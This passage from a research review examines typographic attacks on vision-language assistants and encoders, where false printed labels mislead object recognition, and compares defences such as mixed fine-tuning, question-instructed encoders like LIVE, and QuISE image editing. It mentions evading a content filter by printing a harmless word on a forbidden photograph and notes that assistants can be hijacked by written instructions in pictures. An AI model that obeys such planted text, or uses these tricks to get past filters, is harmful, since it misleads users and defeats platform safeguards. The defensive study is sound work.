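| Describe first | 96.6 | 76.1 | 71.4 | 68.4 |
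| Trained to ignore text | 98.4 | 99.0 | 80.9 | 72.8 |
| Trained on both kinds | 98.0 | 98.5 | 84.3 | 85.3 |

Describing the picture first doubled the time per answer and made both assistants worse at reading. Training the models to ignore text nearly removed the effect of false labels, but it also reduced their ability to read, by amounts that varied widely. On original photographs, Qwen's reading score fell by fewer than 4 points, LLaVA-1.5-7B's fell by 19, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's fell from 54.5% to 15.3%. When asked about the writing in one picture after this training, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "computer monitor" instead of "iMac".

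Training on both kinds of question protected the assistants almost as well and left most of their reading ability intact. The reading score of SmolVLM, the smallest of the six, fell from 72.3% to 68.9%, while Llama 3.2's rose from 65.5% to 81.3%. Some of that gain probably came from practice on similar questions, because the training and test questions about text both come from TextVQA.

Qwen also largely kept its ability to read on four sets of questions about diagrams, charts, documents and infographics. It averaged 85.1% before the training, 84.7% after training on both kinds, and 77.6% after training to ignore text. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the training took two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

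Waseda and colleagues also examined where LLaVA-1.5-7B directed its attention, relative to when it was asked for a general description. In one example, the unchanged model attended strongly to the false label "Remote Control" in its last layer. After either kind of training, the model still attended to the label in a middle layer but later shifted to the monitor. This is only one image, but it is consistent with the model reading the label and then discounting it.

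### Which part needs the training

Waseda and colleagues then repeated the mixed training with the added matrices in only the assistant's encoder or only its language model.

| Assistant and part trained | Object, original | Object, attacked | Text, original | Text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, encoder only | 90.8 | 83.8 | 41.7 | 38.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, language model only | 97.2 | 97.8 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
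| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, encoder only | 96.9 | 62.3 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, language model only | 97.9 | 98.5 | 83.2 | 84.7 |

Training only the language model worked nearly as well as training both parts, even though it left the encoder's output unchanged. That output must therefore already have contained enough evidence about both the objects and the words. Training only the encoder left Qwen at 62.3% on attacked object questions, below the 65.9% it scored with no training. Waseda and colleagues conclude that selective text use depends mainly on the language model's reasoning.

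The Qwen result for the encoder is suspect, however, because its other three scores match the unchanged model's to a tenth of a point. Training that altered the encoder would be very unlikely to leave all three the same. Perhaps the training had almost no effect on Qwen's encoder, or someone copied three figures from the wrong row.

LLaVA gives better evidence. Training its encoder raised accuracy on questions about objects in attacked images by 10 points, but lowered reading accuracy on the original photographs by 8. We would expect this trade-off from the fixed-weight argument, because an encoder that doesn't receive the question can only reduce the influence of text for all questions at once.

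Liu and colleagues also found in their concept-localisation tests that changing the encoder alone did little to help assistants. Switching off reading heads raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on RIO-Bench's attacked object questions by less than 2 points, whereas Waseda and colleagues' mixed training raised it from 72.4% to 98.7%.

A better language model can also resist false labels without reading less. Westerhoff and colleagues point out that the larger LLaVA models are better both at resisting misleading notes and at reading tests. They cite a contrary 2024 result by Kimura and colleagues, in which the assistants that read best were the easiest to hijack with written instructions. The two results may both be right, because following an instruction in a picture is a different failure from misnaming an object.

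None of this shows that an encoder cannot learn to choose when to read. The encoders that Waseda and colleagues trained had no access to the question, so they had nothing to base a choice on.

### Ignoring the label or rejecting it

In every attacked object question, the printed word is one of the wrong options. An assistant can therefore gain by ruling out whichever option is printed on the picture. This rule uses the text as evidence against that option instead of ignoring it.

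The scores give some evidence that the model uses the printed label to eliminate an option. An assistant that ignored the label should do equally well on attacked photographs and the originals. After training to ignore text, Qwen scored 98.4% on the originals and 99.7% on the hardest attacks, or about 50 mistakes compared with about 10 among the 3,166 photographs. The hardest attacks print the option that is easiest to confuse with the right one. They did the most damage before training and the least afterwards, as one would expect if the model eliminates the printed option. However, the training examples all had added words on them, so the models may also simply be more used to such pictures.

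Typo-D, the benchmark of Cheng and colleagues, offers two answers to each question and prints the wrong one on the picture, so a model could get every attacked picture right by rejecting the printed answer. After LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained on both kinds of question, its score rose from 62.2% to 91.7% on the attacked pictures and fell from 94.9% to 86.3% on the clean ones. On the counting questions it scored 75.8% on clean pictures and 87.1% when a wrong number appeared on them, so the wrong number helped it choose the right answer. The larger LLaVA showed no such effect, but its score on the attacked pictures also rose much less, from 48.5% to 62.5%.

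The open-ended questions partly check whether the improvement is real, because they have no options to eliminate. An answer earns a point if a correct class is among the five class names closest to it in CLIP's text embeddings, and loses a point if the printed word is among them. Before training, Qwen scored 59.6 on original photographs and 26.0 on attacked ones. After the mixed training, it scored 61.5 and 53.9. A model has to name the object itself to earn those points, so a large part of the improvement is probably real.

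The remaining gap of 7.6 points may be partly due to the scoring. If a photograph shows a dog and the printed word is "cat", the answer "dog" may well have "cat" among its five closest names, and the correct answer would then score zero. However, a model that never names the printed object would also avoid the penalty, so the open-ended questions cannot rule out that behaviour.

The added label is never true in RIO-Bench's object questions. Some of the original writing in the photographs surely names what it is attached to, but the benchmark does not vary this writing. As in SCAM, a model can therefore score well by treating every added label as false, even if it would misname the contents of a correctly labelled jar.

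The program that adds the words also uses only one typeface. The mixed training raised Qwen's reading score under attack to 85.3%, above its 84.3% on the original photographs, so the model may have learned to recognise the added lettering by its appearance. Waseda and colleagues did not test the trained assistants on handwritten notes.

### Giving the question to the encoder

Mao, Lin and Chu (2026), in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, built the kind of encoder that the RIO-Bench test leaves out. Their system, LIVE, comes from Google and starts from a trained SigLIP or SigLIP 2 model. It computes an embedding in four steps:

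1. SigLIP's text encoder, which stays frozen, turns the question into a vector.
2. A single trained layer converts that vector into one or more extra tokens of the kind that the vision network processes.
3. The network places these tokens in front of the patch tokens and runs all of them through its layers together, so each patch can gather information from the question.
4. The output is one embedding for this picture and this question.

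In the fixed-weight argument's notation, λ becomes λ(q), which can differ from question to question. The additions bring about 13 million parameters to the largest network's original 878 million.

The training data consist of 16.4 million triplets of a picture, a question and an answer. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the questions and answers after receiving ImageNet's training pictures and a request for "interesting visual questions". The frozen text encoder turns each answer into a vector, separately from the question. The loss is

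L = −average over i, j of log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−yᵢⱼ (k zᵢ·aⱼ + b))) ]

Here zᵢ is the embedding of picture i under question i, and aⱼ is the embedding of answer j. The label yᵢⱼ is 1 when the answer belongs to that picture and question and −1 otherwise, and the scale k and offset b are learned in training. This is SigLIP's yes-or-no loss with answers in place of captions.

The question influences the embedding because each ImageNet picture appears with about 13 different questions. The embedding of the apple with the "iPod" note should be close to "an apple" for one question and close to "iPod" for another. An encoder that ignored the question would produce the same embedding both times, and could at best place it between the two answers.

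Mao and colleagues chose questions rather than captions as the guiding text because, if the guiding text resembled the target, the network could match the two texts and learn little about the picture. CLIP can take a similar shortcut when captions repeat the words printed in an image.

### What the instructed encoder does with printed words

Mao and colleagues printed the name of one ImageNet category on a picture of another. When instructed to read the text, LIVE gave the printed category 38.99% of the time, compared with 10.48% for plain SigLIP 2, which takes no instructions. They also put a sticker with a false category name in the middle of each picture and instructed LIVE with "Ignoring text, what is the object?" LIVE named the object correctly in 51.48% of the pictures, compared with 48.31% for SigLIP 2.

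The encoder thus responds to the question in both directions, but much more strongly when the question asks for the text. If the two tests used the same pictures, plain SigLIP 2 chose the printed name only about one time in ten, and most of its mistakes were other wrong answers, perhaps because the sticker hid part of the object, so an instruction to ignore text had few mistakes to correct. Mao and colleagues also warn that the text encoder may not represent negation reliably, and "ignoring text" is a kind of negation.

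The tests are also narrow. The words are names of ImageNet categories, the pictures come from ImageNet, and LIVE learned from ImageNet's training set. The tests include nothing like a handwritten note, a sentence or an invoice. A score of 39% is also modest for single printed words. Materzyńska and colleagues reported much higher scores for plain CLIP, but on images that contained only the word.

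The best-known claim for LIVE is that it scores 76.3% on MMVP, a test of easily confused pairs of pictures, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier system. These figures are probably not comparable. Mao and colleagues, who report them, say that guessing would score 50%, yet most of the encoders they list score below 40%, which makes sense only if those encoders had to get both pictures of a pair right to earn credit. The earlier encoders' scores in each of the nine categories are multiples of one fifteenth, while several of LIVE's are multiples of one thirtieth, as if LIVE had earned credit for each picture separately.

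LIVE is one of several recent encoders that take language as an input. *Steerable Visual Representations* (2026) describes SteerViT, which adds attention layers to every other block of a trained vision network so that the patch tokens can draw on a text prompt. *iGVLM* (2026) describes a design for assistants in which a summary of the instruction adjusts every block of a frozen CLIP encoder. The question shapes the image features before they reach the language model, so both the encoder and the language model can act on the question.

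Using the question to extract image features does not by itself protect an assistant from misleading printed text. *Query-adaptive Recurrent Tokenization* (2026) notes that InstructBLIP uses a small network to extract image features according to the instruction. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, printed wrong answers still often misled InstructBLIP.

### Deciding outside both networks

A third design changes neither network. QuISE, the method of Lu and colleagues, edits the picture with the question in mind:

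1. The assistant reads the text in the picture and picks out the words that could affect its answer to this question, and a separate program locates them.
2. An editing program replaces those words with words unrelated to both the question and the picture. It does this twice, with different replacements.
3. The assistant answers the question for both edited pictures.
4. If the two answers agree, QuISE returns that answer. If they differ, it returns the answer for the original picture.

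When the question is about the writing, the two edited pictures should lead to different answers, and QuISE uses the original picture instead. Both edits should lead to the same answer, unaffected by the false label, when the question is about an object.

Across three collections of attacks, QuISE raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 46.8% to 78.0%, and that of GPT-4.1-mini, whose weights are not public, from 72.7% to 85.8%. On ordinary questions that require reading, Qwen kept about 80% of its score with QuISE and about 40% with a single edit and no comparison.

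Losing a fifth of its reading ability is a serious drawback for a general assistant. The losses presumably occur when both edited pictures lead to the same wrong answer. If a jar of white powder is correctly labelled "salt", both edits remove the label, so the assistant may answer "sugar" twice, and QuISE would then overrule a correct answer.

Lu and colleagues also tested what makes a replacement word harmless, using 1,810 pictures. Words unrelated to the question did little harm, whether or not they matched the picture. Among words that could answer the question, accuracy was 10 to 12 points higher when the picture supported the word than when it contradicted it. Assistants therefore already disregard much irrelevant writing without help, but they lack a way to judge writing that could answer the question but is false, and knowing the question does not give them one.

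### Computing cost and stored embeddings

An ordinary encoder processes a picture once. A language model can then answer any number of questions from the same patch tokens, and a search service can compare the same stored embedding with every query. LIVE's output is valid only for the question it was computed with, so the vision network has to run again on every picture for each new question.

This difference makes LIVE impractical for searching a large collection. Suppose a service holds a billion pictures and one processor can encode a thousand per second (an invented speed). Encoding them all again for a single new query would take that processor more than eleven days, whereas comparing the query with stored embeddings takes a tiny fraction of the computation. The service could use LIVE to re-examine the few hundred best matches from an ordinary index, but it would miss any picture that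 the ordinary embedding ranked too low.

LIVE needs little computation when the question is known in advance and each picture arrives once. On a packing line, for example, the question for every box might be "Is the lid closed?" The question's vector needs computing only once, and no language model has to run. LIVE's largest network has about 0.9 billion parameters, against roughly 13 billion for the LLaVA model in Mao and colleagues' comparison. On 500 questions from GQA, a test about objects and their relations, a smaller LIVE network scored 71.2% and LLaVA 63.3%. However, LIVE chose its answers from a list, which is probably easier than writing them.

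The assistant already runs its language model, so leaving the decision there adds no computation to each answer. The extra training also takes much less compute. Waseda and colleagues used 16,000 examples and one processor, while Mao and colleagues ran 122,000 steps of 8,192 triplets on 256 cores of Google's TPU processors. But Mao and colleagues were training a general-purpose encoder, whereas Waseda and colleagues were adjusting an assistant that someone else had already trained with far more compute.

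### Systems that have no question to guide them

A search index has to encode each picture before anyone has typed a query, and LIVE has no good default for this case. Its largest version classified 49.32% of ImageNet pictures correctly without an instruction, and 68.18% with the best instruction that Gemini generated, "Classify the main object". Mao and colleagues attribute the low score without an instruction to training on more complicated questions. They had no systematic way of finding good instructions, and if they chose this one by its score on the same pictures, 68.18% is somewhat optimistic.

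A general instruction can also work much worse than a specific one. When Mao and colleagues replaced the specific questions with "Caption the image", accuracy on GQA fell from 67.4% to 13.1%.

An index could store two LIVE embeddings for each picture, one for "What is the main object?" and one for "What does the text say?" This doubles the storage but lets the service wait for the query before choosing which set to search. The choice is easy for "photos of wolves" but harder for "Jaguar", which might mean the animal, the car or the name over a dealership. With one ordinary embedding per picture, the service can make this choice only through the wording of the query, and the fixed-weight argument applies to whatever the wording cannot separate.

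A content filter, which checks uploads against a platform's rules, has no user asking a question, but its operator can write fixed questions in advance. The filter needs to examine both the scene and the words, because a threat may appear only in the writing, and someone may print "kitten" across a forbidden photograph to make it look harmless. If a single score combines the two, the harmless word can cancel the evidence from the photograph. The filter can prevent this by scoring the scene and the words separately and flagging the picture if either score is high enough. LIVE could produce both scores by running twice with fixed instructions, and an ordinary encoder could do so with two sets of labels, to the extent that those labels separate writing from scenery. An assistant could answer both questions from one set of patch tokens, but running a language model on every upload may cost more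 than a large platform would accept.

Filters that select training data by CLIP score compare each image only with its caption. If a caption quotes a poster, the filter cannot determine whether the match should count, because that depends on what the people who train the next model want it to learn. T-MARS covers the text in every picture before scoring it, so the filter's designer, rather than the encoder or a language model, decides whether text should be read.
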